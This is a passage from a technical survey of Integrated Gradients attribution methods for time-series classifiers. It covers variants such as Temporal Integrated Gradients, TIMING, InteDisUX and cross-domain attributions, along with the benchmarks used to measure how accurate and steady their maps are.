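Jang and colleagues raise two objections to the straight path from a zero baseline. The first is that the path scales every time step by the same factor. In the three-step example, x2 is twice as large as x1 at every point on the path. In a heartbeat, the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave all shrink in proportion. The method therefore never computes gradients on a series in which one wave is missing and the others remain, although a classifier may well depend on how the waves relate to each other.

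An extreme case is a classifier that first divides each series by its own standard deviation. Its output is the same for a beat at 2% of its amplitude as at 100%, so the attributions collected between those two points add up to zero, however confident the prediction is. This objection is weaker for other baselines. For example, the proportions between the waves change along the path from a resting beat to an abnormal one, though all at the same pace.

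The second objection is that the intermediate series may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on. Heartbeats differ in height between people, so a beat at 70% of its amplitude may be ordinary, but one at 5% is not, and the network's output there may be unreliable. This part of the path can matter a lot. In the harvester photograph of Miglani and colleagues, almost all of the rise in the class score came in the first third of the path, where the input looks least like a photograph.

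*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) takes the argument further with a forecasting example that has two time steps. Suppose that in all real data the second value, x2, is twice the first, x1. Model A outputs x2, and Model B outputs x2 + (x2 − 2·x1). The term in brackets is zero for real data, so both models give the same output on it. For the series (1, 2) and a zero baseline, however, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (0, 2) for A and (−2, 4) for B. In the paper's test, the same kind of discrepancy appeared for both plain Integrated Gradients and Temporal Integrated Gradients, a variant described below.

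In this example, every point on the path is realistic because scaling keeps the second value at twice the first. The discrepancy comes from the gradients, which measure how the output changes when x1 changes and x2 does not, so a path that stays closer to real series would not remove it.

Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the map. The paper requires that two models with the same outputs on real data get the same attributions, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary recordings. For someone worried about attackers, the difference between the models matters, because raising x1 alone by 0.1 lowers the output of B by 0.2 and leaves the output of A unchanged. Explainers that replace a value with realistic substitutes have the opposite weakness. Two of them, FIT and WinIT, correctly gave x1 an attribution of zero for a model like B, but they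 also gave it zero for a model that used it.

Researchers have proposed several variants of Integrated Gradients to address these objections. The ones below were designed for time series. Others, which bend the path to make the attributions more stable, are covered later with the defences.

### Temporal Integrated Gradients

Enguehard proposed Temporal Integrated Gradients, which changes one time step at a time. To get the attributions for time step t:

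1. Cut off everything after t.
2. Keep all earlier time steps at their real values.
3. Apply Integrated Gradients to the values at t alone, so that only they move from the baseline to their real values.

With x(t) for the row of values at time step t, the formula is

TIG(t, d) = [x(t, d) − x′(t, d)] × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x(1), …, x(t−1), x′(t) + α(x(t) − x′(t))) / ∂x(t, d) dα

The intermediate series differ from a real recording only at their last time step, and later measurements cannot influence the attribution of earlier ones. This suits a model that updates its prediction as data arrive, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of dying every hour. But if a classifier was trained on complete heartbeats, its training data included no beats that stop before the spike, so cutting the series short may itself create an out-of-distribution input.

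For the three-step example, suppose the model treats missing values as zeros. With only x1 present, the product x1·x2 is zero whatever x1 is, so x1 gets 0. When x2 is added, x1 is already at 1, so x2 gets the whole product, 2. x3 gets 0.5, so the result is (0, 2, 0.5), compared with (1, 1, 0.5) for the plain method. When two time steps matter only in combination, the later one receives all the attribution from that combination.

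The method needs a separate integral for every time step. For the one-second heartbeat with 50 integration steps, that is 360 × 50 = 18,000 gradient computations instead of 50, although the shortened series are on average half as long. Enguehard's paper gives no test results.

The same library offers Time Forward Tunnel, which also cuts the series at t but then runs an ordinary explainer on everything that remains. When used with Integrated Gradients, it shrinks x1 and x2 together again, and the result for the example is (0, 1, 0.5).

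### MaskingIG, RandIG and TIMING

Jang and colleagues instead keep part of the series at its real values while the rest shrinks. A mask M is a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the series. Where M is 1, the value shrinks towards zero, and where M is 0, it stays as recorded. With ⊙ for multiplication cell by cell, they define MaskingIG as

MaskingIG(t, d) = x(t, d) × M(t, d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x) / ∂x(t, d) dα

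With a single mask, RandIG is ordinary Integrated Gradients with a baseline in which only the masked values are zero. The intermediate series stay closer to the real one than with an all-zero baseline, and some of them break the relations between time steps, for example by shrinking the QRS complex while the T wave keeps its height. One mask gives no information about the values it leaves unchanged, so RandIG draws many random masks. Each value shrinks with probability p, independently of the others, and its attribution is the average over the masks in which it shrinks.

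In the three-step example with p = 0.5, x2 also shrinks in half of the masks in which x1 shrinks, and x1 then gets 1, as with the plain method. In the other half, x2 stays at 2, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 2 throughout and x1 gets 2. The average is 1.5, and the same reasoning gives 1.5 for x2. x3 gets 0.5 in every case because it does not interact with the other values. The attributions (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) sum to 3.5, but the output differs by only 2.5 between the series and the zero baseline, so completeness does not hold.

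For any p, x1 gets an attribution of 2 − p. When p = 1, all the values shrink together and RandIG is the same as Integrated Gradients. As p approaches 0, x1 shrinks alone and its attribution approaches 2, which is how much the output falls when x1 is set to zero. RandIG therefore lies between dividing the output among the values and measuring the effect of deleting each one. Measuring deletions counts a shared effect once for every value that shares it.

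Independent masking leaves isolated points of the real series among shrunken neighbours, which looks like noise. TIMING, the method that Jang and colleagues recommend, keeps whole segments instead. It works as follows:

1. For each point on the path, scale the series by α.
2. Choose n segments at random, each in one channel and with a length between a set minimum and maximum, and restore their real values.
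3. Compute the gradients, and ignore those inside the restored segments.
4. For each cell, average the gradients over the points at which it was not restored, and multiply by its real value.

TIMING draws a new random mask at each point on the path instead of running Integrated Gradients in full for every mask. It therefore needs as many gradient computations as the plain method, and Jang and colleagues prove that its expected result is the same as that of the full runs. On hospital records, it took about 0.04 seconds per sample. Because the masks are random, two runs can give slightly different attribution maps.

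The number and length of the segments have to fit the data. The standard setting for the hospital records is 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps. Each record has 48 hourly steps and 32 channels, so this setting restores roughly 60% of its values at each point of the path. In a heartbeat with one channel and 360 time steps, the same setting would restore more than 90% of the values. Almost none of them would shrink together, and the attributions would be close to the effects of deleting small pieces of the beat.

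TIMING scored somewhat higher than Integrated Gradients in most of the tests by Jang and colleagues, but those tests remove points from the series, which is close to what TIMING itself does.

### Attributions for segments

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, address a different problem, which is where to draw the boundaries when adding up attributions over time. Their method leaves the baseline and the path as they are, so both objections to the straight path still apply. It adds up the ordinary attributions within a segment s:

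SIG(s) = Σ IG(t), summed over all time steps t in s

In the three-step example, a segment with x1 and x2 gets 2, and a segment with x3 alone gets 0.5.

To find the boundaries, InteDisUX starts with many short segments of equal length and computes two quantities for each possible merger of two neighbours. The discrimination gain is the increase in the average distance between the shapes of neighbouring segments. The faithfulness gain is the increase in how far the probability of the true class falls when the most important segment is reversed in time. InteDisUX then carries out the merger with the highest discrimination gain among those for which neither gain is negative, and repeats until no such merger is left.

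A merged segment's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the two segments it combines, so the method computes Integrated Gradients only once. The search adds ordinary runs of the classifier. Starting from 20 segments, it examines at most 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 merges.

On 12 datasets and five kinds of network, InteDisUX's explanations scored higher on faithfulness than those of LIMESegment, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the series. This comparison favors InteDisUX because it uses the same faithfulness measure to choose its segments. In a fairer test, both explainers used the segments chosen by LIMESegment, and the sums of Integrated Gradients still did better on 11 of the 12 datasets.

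The measure has two weaknesses. Reversing a flat or symmetrical segment barely changes the series, even if the classifier depends on that segment. The method also needs the true class, which nobody knows for a new patient.

### Attributions for frequencies and other components

Sometimes no individual time step or segment is a meaningful unit. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) illustrate this in *Time series saliency maps* with a small hand-built network that distinguishes waves of about 1 hertz from waves of about 4 hertz. Integrated Gradients highlights time steps at regular intervals, which does not show that the network responds to frequency. Their method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, gives the whole attribution to the single frequency in the wave.

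The method uses a transform T that turns the series x into components z = T(x), such as frequencies. The transform must be differentiable and must have an inverse T⁻¹ that recovers the series. For real-valued components, with the transformed baseline z′ = T(x′), the formula is

IG(i) = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(T⁻¹(z′ + α(z − z′))) / ∂zᵢ dα

Each integration step requires an extra inverse transform to convert the intermediate components back into a series for the unchanged classifier. The Fourier transform splits a series into frequencies and produces complex numbers, so the method treats the real and imaginary parts of each number as two inputs and adds their attributions.

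We can transform the three-step series by replacing x1 and x2 with their average, s = 1.5, and half their difference, h = (x1 − x2)/2 = −0.5. Since x1·x2 = s² − h², the model becomes s² − h² + x3. With a zero baseline, the attributions are 2.25 for s, −0.25 for h and 0.5 for x3. They still sum to 2.5, but they now show that the output comes mostly from the average of the first two values and that the difference between those values slightly lowers it.

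This transform is linear, as are the Fourier transform and independent component analysis (ICA), which separates a recording into statistically independent sources. For a linear transform, a straight path between components is also a straight path between series. The classifier therefore receives the same intermediate series as with the plain method, including any out-of-distribution ones, and the transform changes only how the output is divided up.

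Kechris and colleagues used ICA to split brain recordings into components, then attributed the output of a seizure-detection network to those components. In one recording, the component with most of the seizure activity got the highest attribution, and the components with muscle noise got almost none. They then tested the ranking on the first detected seizure of each recording session. Removing the top component changed the seizure probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.01 for a random component. Keeping only the top component changed the probability by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random one.

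In another test, removing the top 3% of frequencies from the input of a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute. Removing the top 3% of time steps changed it by only 10. These results are hard to compare because removing one frequency alters the entire trace, while removing one time step alters a single value. Removing random frequencies, a more informative comparison, changed the estimate by 9 beats per minute.

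The user has to choose the transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice still produces a clean-looking but misleading map. Components also make new baselines possible, such as the same recording with one source filtered out. Only that source then differs between the input and the baseline, so integrated gradients attributes the entire change in output to it.

### Which axioms the variants keep

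Changing the path or the baseline can remove some of the properties that distinguish Integrated Gradients from other explainers. In the table, m is the number of integration steps and T the number of time steps.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Symmetry | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | m |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | Within each time step | No | Between channels at the same time step | T × m |
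| RandIG | No | Yes | Yes | m with a new mask at each point |
| TIMING | No | Yes | Not guaranteed | m |
| InteDisUX | Yes | For segments | Yes | m, plus runs to test mergers |
| Cross-domain Integrated Gradients | Yes | For components | For components | m, plus m inverse transforms |

Temporal Integrated Gradients violates sensitivity because it cuts off later values. In the three-step example, x1 gets an attribution of 0 even though setting it to zero would lower the output by 2. At each time step, the channels' attributions add up to the change in output for the shortened series, until the library rescales them.

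Jang and colleagues prove that TIMING satisfies sensitivity. If only one value differs from the baseline, keeping the other values fixed changes nothing, so TIMING gives the same result as Integrated Gradients. Symmetry can fail because random segments cover the middle of a series more often than its ends. Given two interchangeable values, one in the middle and one at the end, TIMING more often keeps the middle one fixed while the end one shrinks than the reverse, so the two can get different attributions.

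All the variants keep implementation invariance, though for Temporal Integrated Gradients the two models being compared must also agree on shortened series. Linearity also holds, except for Temporal Integrated Gradients after rescaling and for InteDisUX when the segments are not fixed in advance. If a hospital averages two classifiers, for example, InteDisUX may divide the series differently for each classifier and for the combined model, leaving no common segments whose attributions could be averaged.

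## How accurate and how steady are the scores without an attacker?

The axioms don't guarantee that the highest attributions fall on the time steps a classifier relies on, or that the attributions stay similar when a recording changes slightly. Researchers have to measure both, and they have no independent record of how a neural network reached its decision to check the attributions against. To measure accuracy, they either create artificial data in which they know which time steps determine the class, or remove the highest-ranked points and check whether the prediction changes.

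### Two ways to test a map

To test attribution maps against a known answer, researchers generate series in which only certain cells, the informative ones, differ between the classes. They train a classifier on these series and compare its maps with the informative cells. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that are highlighted. Suppose 30 of the 360 time steps in an artificial heartbeat are informative, and a map highlights 40 steps, 24 of them informative. Precision is then 24/40 = 0.6, and recall is 24/30 = 0.8.

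Both numbers depend on how high an attribution must be to count as highlighted. Three measures avoid fixing this cut-off:

- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the area under a plot of precision against recall as the cut-off varies.
- AUP, the area under the precision curve, is the average precision over all cut-offs.
- AUR, the area under the recall curve, is the average recall over all cut-offs.

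AUPRC depends only on how the map ranks the cells, whereas AUR also depends on the sizes of the attributions. Suppose an explainer gives the three informative cells attributions of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and every other cell 0. The ranking is perfect, so AUPRC is 1. But if the cut-off runs evenly from 0 to 1, only one of the three cells lies above it for most of the range, and AUR is 0.5. If all three cells had attributions of 1.0, AUR would be 1.

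Scoring a map against planted features can mislead because the classifier may not use all of them. If ten channels carry the same signal, a network can reach perfect accuracy using only two, and a map that correctly highlights those two will have low recall when scored against all ten.

Removal tests also work on real recordings. The experimenter replaces the highest-ranked values with something neutral, such as zero or the channel's average, and runs the classifier again. A large change in the prediction is evidence that the map is accurate. However, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned for images, the prediction may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the classifier on altered series, but they then test a different model. The prediction can also stay the same even if the classifier used the removed values, because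 the remaining values may carry the same information.

Some removal tests measure the drop in accuracy instead of the change in the prediction. Jang and colleagues object that accuracy depends on the true labels. If a classifier relies on a misleading pattern, removing that pattern can raise its accuracy, so a map that correctly highlights the pattern scores poorly.

### A negative result from 2020

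*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad comparison of explainers on series with several channels. The researchers built 70 artificial datasets, with 50 time steps and 50 channels per series. The background came from seven random processes, such as plain noise or sine waves with noise. In most datasets, they added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block was large or small, and either stayed in place or moved from series to series.

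They trained several kinds of network on these data:

- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the series one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps
- a variant of the LSTM that can look back at earlier inputs directly
- a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the series
- a transformer, which compares all time steps with each other

The reported results cover only networks with more than 95% accuracy. Ismail and colleagues removed the highest-ranked cells until the removed cells held a chosen share d of the total attribution, and replaced them with new values from the background process. Because they knew this process, they could avoid the unnatural inputs that are a problem in removal tests on real data.

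None of the explainers reliably found the informative cells, and many did little better than a random ranking. Ismail and colleagues show the results for Integrated Gradients only in plots, where it does not stand out from the other explainers. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer. For the LSTM, removing the highest-ranked cells did not clearly lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

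The explainers mostly found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the channels at those steps, whether or not they were informative. The two kinds of test also disagreed: in most cases, the explainers whose highlighted inputs lowered accuracy fastest when removed had the lowest precision and recall.

Ismail and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into time series of three shapes: 28 channels by 28 time steps, 2 channels by 392 steps, and 1 channel by 784 steps. The TCN's maps were easy to interpret for the single-channel version and harder for the other two. This is encouraging for a one-lead heartbeat, which also has a single channel, but the evidence is only a few example maps. The cause of the difference remained an open question.

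### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the explainers found time steps more reliably than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), can be added to any explainer:

1. Compute the attribution map of the original series.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. This sum is the time score. Repeat for every time step.
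3. At time steps whose time score exceeds a threshold, do the same for one channel at a time to get channel scores. At all other time steps, set the channel scores to zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score to get the final score of each cell.

For a series with 50 time steps and 50 channels, TSR needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 extra maps if its threshold excludes 90% of the time steps. With Integrated Gradients and 50 integration steps per map, that is 15,000 gradient computations. The final scores are also unsigned and no longer add up to the change in output, so TSR loses two of the main advantages of Integrated Gradients.

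The published figures are for the TCN, and they include three explainers besides integrated gradients: the plain gradient (with and without TSR), SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP averages the maps that DeepLIFT produces for several baselines.

| Explainer | AUPRC, fixed block | AUR, fixed block | AUPRC, moving block | AUR, moving block |
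|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.457 | 0.225 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.451 | 0.241 | 0.395 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.456 |

TSR had the best score in every column, but the scores are still low. The fixed block covers more than 35% of the cells, so a random map's precision would also average more than 35%.

The AUR columns are nearly uninformative because Ismail and colleagues weight each cell by its attribution. A map that puts all its attribution on informative cells has an AUR of about 0.5, because the top cells with a share d of the attribution have a recall of d. A random map also has an expected recall of d, so its AUR is about 0.5 too.

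TSR also improved the example maps of most other explainers, including Integrated Gradients. The exceptions were SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which both add random noise to the input.

### Rebuilding a prediction from the top down

*Time to Focus*, a 2022 benchmark by Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, tested real recordings by adding points instead of removing them. They started from an all-zero series, filled in the real values in order of attribution, and recorded how much of each series they had to restore before 90% of the predictions matched the original ones. The classifier was AlexNet, an image network that they adapted to time series, and they used 100 test series per dataset.

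| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 11% | 6% |
| Pen movements (CharacterTrajectories) | 12% | 15% |
| Engine recordings (FordA) | 70% | 44% |

Feature ablation replaces one value at a time and measures the change in output. It needed fewer points than Integrated Gradients for the heartbeat and engine recordings, and slightly more for the pen movements. The number of points needed varied more between datasets than between the two explainers.

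The low figure for heartbeats may not mean the ranking is good, because the comparison doesn't include a random ranking. The classifier assigns some class even to the all-zero series, so beats of that class match from the start. If that class is common in the dataset, a poor ranking could reach 90% quickly.

### Why opposite signs cancel

Jang and colleagues argued in 2025 that removal tests had underrated Integrated Gradients. Most of these tests remove many points at once and measure the total change in the prediction, so the effects of points that support the predicted class can cancel the effects of points that count against it.

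Suppose removing one strong point from a heartbeat lowers the probability of "normal" by 0.30, and removing another raises it by 0.28. Removing one weak point lowers it by 0.05, and removing a second lowers it by 0.04. If these effects are additive, removing both strong points lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing both weak points lowers it by 0.09. An explainer that ranks the weak points first therefore scores better on the test.

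Jang and colleagues propose removing points one at a time and adding up the absolute changes. They call the result the cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

CPD(x) = Σ ‖F(x↑ₖ) − F(x↑ₖ₊₁)‖₁, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

Here x↑ₖ is the series after we remove the k points with the highest absolute attributions, and F returns the probabilities of all classes. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. Higher values are better. If we count only the probability of "normal", the strong points in the example now give 0.58 and the weak ones 0.09.

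The companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the points with the lowest absolute attributions first:

CPP(x) = Σ ‖F(x↓ₖ) − F(x↓ₖ₊₁)‖₁, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

Lower values are better, because removing points that the map ranks as unimportant should barely change the prediction.

### Results on hospital records

The main test used the hospital records mentioned earlier, from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III. Jang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 22,988 admissions to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They then compared Integrated Gradients and TIMING, their variant of it, with several explainers designed for time series. These included Extrmask and ContraLSP, which learn which values to mask, and TimeX++, which trains a second model to imitate the classifier.

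| Explainer | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% together (lower is better) | CPD for K = 50 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |

The first two rows use the same attributions. Ranking them by signed instead of absolute value moves Integrated Gradients from behind Extrmask to the best score in the table on the older test. The signed ranking first removes the points that support the prediction, so their effects don't cancel. This is good evidence that the older test rewards points with matching signs.

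In a two-class problem, the CPD formula counts every change in probability twice, because the other class's probability moves by the same amount. A CPD of 0.342 therefore means that the predicted probability of death moved by a total of 0.171 as 50 of the record's 1,536 values were removed.

TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients is small here, at 0.024, and each score has a standard error of 0.021 over five repetitions. When Jang and colleagues replaced removed values with averages instead of zeros, the scores fell to 0.177 for TIMING and 0.172 for Integrated Gradients. TIMING's advantage varied widely across the other datasets. With 10% of the points replaced by zeros, its CPD was 110% higher for boiler faults but only 1% higher for distinguishing two freezers by their power use.

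Replacing values with zeros may favour Integrated Gradients over learned masks, because the method's baseline is also zero. But this does not explain its whole lead. When 10% of the MIMIC-III values were replaced with averages, Integrated Gradients still scored 0.243, compared with 0.154 for Extrmask and 0.017 for TimeX++. Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, scored 0.250, the same as TIMING.

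Jang and colleagues' CPP plots show that removing values Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked as unimportant still changed the predictions considerably. Jang and colleagues say this happens because learned masks tend to give no importance to values that count against the predicted class.

CPD is also biased, because it depends on the order in which points are removed as well as on which points are removed. Suppose a patient's predicted probability of death is 0.50, and removing each of 20 measurements shifts the log-odds by 1, up for ten of them and down for the other ten. If downward and upward removals alternate, the probability swings between 0.50 and 0.27 and moves by a total of 4.6. If the ten downward removals come first, the probability falls almost to 0 and then returns to 0.50, for a total of 1.0. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating the signs can inflate the score. This effect may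 explain part of the gap between 0.342 and 0.248 in the table, since a ranking by absolute value can mix the signs by chance.

### High precision but weak recall

Integrated Gradients did worse at finding planted answers. In the artificial dataset Switch-Feature, each series has 100 time steps and three channels. A hidden state determines which channel affects the label at each step, and it stays the same from one step to the next about 95% of the time. The correct map therefore highlights one channel per step, or 100 of the 300 cells. Jang and colleagues report these results:

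| Explainer | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |

Nearly all the cells that Integrated Gradients scores highly are informative, but it gives many other informative cells low scores. A doctor reading a map of these scores could be more confident that a highlighted cell is informative than that a blank cell is uninformative.

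Jang and colleagues reply that a planted answer describes how the data arose, which may differ from what the network learned. If the network relied strongly on some of the informative cells and weakly on the rest, a low AUR would be correct. Part of the gap may also come from the measure itself, because software usually rescales attributions to between 0 and 1 before varying the cut-off, which favours learned masks with many values close to 1. AUPRC would help distinguish a poor ranking from an uneven spread of scores, but Jang and colleagues report only AUP and AUR.

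Learned masks were also less dependable than these figures suggest. On State, another artificial dataset with a hidden state, Extrmask had an AUR of only 0.012.

### When only one class reacts

Removal tests can also mislead when a classifier associates the replacement value with a particular class. For example, if a heartbeat classifier treats a flat trace as normal, flattening parts of a normal beat only strengthens the prediction. The test then marks the attribution map as wrong, even if it is accurate. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on four single-channel datasets.

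Baer and colleagues used a measure called the degradation score (DS). They removed the highest-ranked points in steps of 2% of the series, up to half of it, and then repeated this with the lowest-ranked points. With p_low(i) and p_high(i) for the probability of the predicted class after step i of the two removals, the score is

DS = (1/m) × Σ [p_low(i) − p_high(i)], summed over all m steps

A positive score means that removing high-ranked points lowers the probability more than removing low-ranked ones. To detect differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class averages. With more classes, it is half the average of these differences over all pairs of classes.

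The scores for Integrated Gradients changed greatly with the replacement value and the penalty. ResNet and InceptionTime are two convolutional networks.

| Dataset and network | Replacement | Average DS | DS after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Local average | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Local average | 0.198 | 0.018 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Random noise | −0.105 | −0.214 |
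| ElectricDevices, ResNet | Local average | 0.236 | 0.130 |

Baer and colleagues sampled both classes equally, so the first row implies class averages of about 0.35 and 0. The test supports the attributions for one class and shows no effect for the other. The two Wafer rows use the same classifier and attributions, but the ranking looks better than its reverse with one replacement and worse with the other.

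A low score after the penalty does not prove that the explainer is bad, because one class may be defined by a pattern and the other by its absence. In that case, deleting parts of a series from the second class cannot make it look like the first. Integrated Gradients still scored higher than the plain gradient in many of the comparisons. For FordA with InceptionTime and zeros as replacements, the plain gradient scored −0.096 before the penalty and −0.197 after it.

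The same problem could affect CPD, which also relies on replacement values. In MIMIC-III, zeros might make a record look like that of a patient who survives, and the score would then come mainly from patients with high predicted risk. Jang and colleagues report averages over all patients, so we can't rule this out from their tables.

### Shifted windows and swapped channels

A map can also be unsteady, which means it changes when the recording changes in a way that should not matter. Monitoring systems often cut a long recording into overlapping windows, so the same heartbeat may appear late in one window and early in the next. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) tests whether the same time steps keep their ranking across such windows.

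They simulated the overlap by placing each one-channel series in a larger table with four channels and about 1.7 times as many time steps, and filling the rest with random noise. They trained each network on all three versions of the data, with the real series starting at the beginning, in the middle or near the end. They then compared the attribution rankings within the real series.

In a second test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the channel that held the real series with a noise channel. The order of the channels has no meaning, so the attributions should move with the series.

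They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in the opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For Integrated Gradients, the averages for a record of electricity demand and an ECG dataset were:

| Network | Electricity, shifted | Electricity, swapped | ECG, shifted | ECG, swapped |
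|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.954 | 0.967 |
| TCN | 0.060 | 0.221 | 0.129 | 0.207 |
| Transformer | 0.026 | 0.123 | 0.315 | 0.415 |

A tau of 0.852 means that about 93% of pairs of attributions kept their order after the shift. Taus of 0.060 and 0.026 mean that only 53% and 51% did, close to the 50% expected by chance. The Pearson correlation, which gives large attributions more weight, was also low, at 0.080 for the TCN and 0.030 for the transformer. Shuffling among tiny attributions therefore does not explain the low taus, even though Kendall's tau counts every pair equally.

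The LSTM's maps were steady because the network relied mostly on the last time steps it read, so Integrated Gradients gave those steps high attributions regardless of where the real series lay. In the electricity data, between 17% and 27% of the cells in the real series ranked among the highest in the table. The real series filled about 15% of the table, so a random ranking would have found about 15% of its cells if the test selected as many top cells as the real series contained.

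For the other networks, a low tau may be due to the classifier as well as the explainer. A transformer can process the same values differently when they move to another position, and an accurate map would then change too.

The swap test is harder to interpret because Balestra and colleagues trained separate networks on the original and swapped data. Two networks can give different maps even without a swap, as Šarčević and Frid found when they repeated the training on brain recordings. Comparing two networks trained on the original data would show how much of the disagreement comes from retraining. Even so, for both the TCN and the transformer, the maps from before and after a swap agreed better, despite the retraining, than the maps a single network gave before and after a shift.

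### Small random changes

Studies from this period used similar words for different properties:

| Source | Term | What changes | Is the classifier retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balestra and colleagues | Consistency | Position of the series in time | No |
| Balestra and colleagues | Robustness | Channel that holds the series | Yes |
| Löffler and colleagues (below) | Robustness | Values, by small random amounts | No |
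| Mercier and colleagues | Sensitivity | Values, by small amounts | No |

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, measured how much an attribution map changes when small random changes affect the input. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is defined for one series as

max ‖M(x̂) − M(x)‖, over sampled series x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ a

M(x) is the attribution map of the series x, and the radius a limits the size of the change. To estimate max-sensitivity, the experimenter samples many altered series within the radius, takes the largest change in the map and averages these maximums over the dataset. Lower values mean steadier maps, although Löffler and colleagues reverse the sign so that higher scores are better. The value also depends on the scale of the map. If one explainer's attributions are half as large as another's but otherwise identical, its max-sensitivity is also halved,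 unless the experimenter rescales the maps first.

In tests on two convolutional networks and six datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input) had the least steady maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, Kernel SHAP and two versions of GradCAM (which uses a network's internal activations) had steadier maps. The discussion of these results does not single out Integrated Gradients. Measuring steadiness took a lot of computation, and one combination of network and dataset reached the 12-day time limit.

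Mercier and colleagues report the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients for only one series per dataset. It ranged from 0.042 for brain recordings to 0.209 for hand gestures, and was 0.046 for heartbeats. The sensitivity of feature ablation ranged from 0.035 to 0.058 across the same six datasets. Integrated Gradients was therefore less steady than feature ablation in most cases, but much steadier than Gradient SHAP, whose sensitivity ranged from 0.66 to 1.04.

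Gradient SHAP draws random samples, so two runs on the same series can give different maps. The high figures for LIME and Kernel SHAP may have the same cause. Kernel SHAP was among the least steady explainers in these tests, but among the steadier ones in tests by Löffler and colleagues, who grouped the time steps into at most 50 segments and used 1,000 samples per map. Settings like these can affect steadiness as much as the choice of explainer.

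A steady map can still be wrong, as Dynamask shows. It learns a mask with values close to 0 or 1, and its sensitivity was 0 on all six datasets, but it needed 55% of the points to restore 90% of the predictions for pen movements, compared with 12% for Integrated Gradients. Löffler and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between robustness and their five other measures of quality. Integrated Gradients did well in their test of whether the map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. It scored below average in a test that removed the highest-ranked points, and its maps for the most and least likely classes were often similar.

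Neither set of figures measures the worst case. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, as in the earlier example with 360 voltages, whereas an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. The largest change in the scores found by random sampling is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget could achieve.

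## Why can a small input change move the scores?

An attacker can move an attribution map further than random noise does. We can see why by differentiating the scores, which gives the rate at which one time step's score changes as the value at another time step changes. This rate depends on the model's curvature, which is how fast its gradient changes as the input changes.

### The derivative of a score

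To keep the notation short, number the cells of the table from 1 to n and use a zero baseline. Let Fᵢ be the gradient of F with respect to value i, and Fᵢⱼ the second derivative, which is the rate at which Fᵢ changes when value j changes. The score of value i is

IG(i) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ Fᵢ(αx) dα

A change in xⱼ can affect this score in two ways. If j = i, it changes the factor in front of the integral. For any j, it also moves the path: if xⱼ rises by a small amount δ, value j rises by αδ at fraction α of the path, and the gradient Fᵢ at that point changes by about αδFᵢⱼ. The response of score i to value j is therefore

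∂IG(i)/∂xⱼ = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ α Fᵢⱼ(αx) dα, plus ∫₀¹ Fᵢ(αx) dα if i = j

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) derives the same expression as a step toward a method that scores pairs of inputs instead of single ones.

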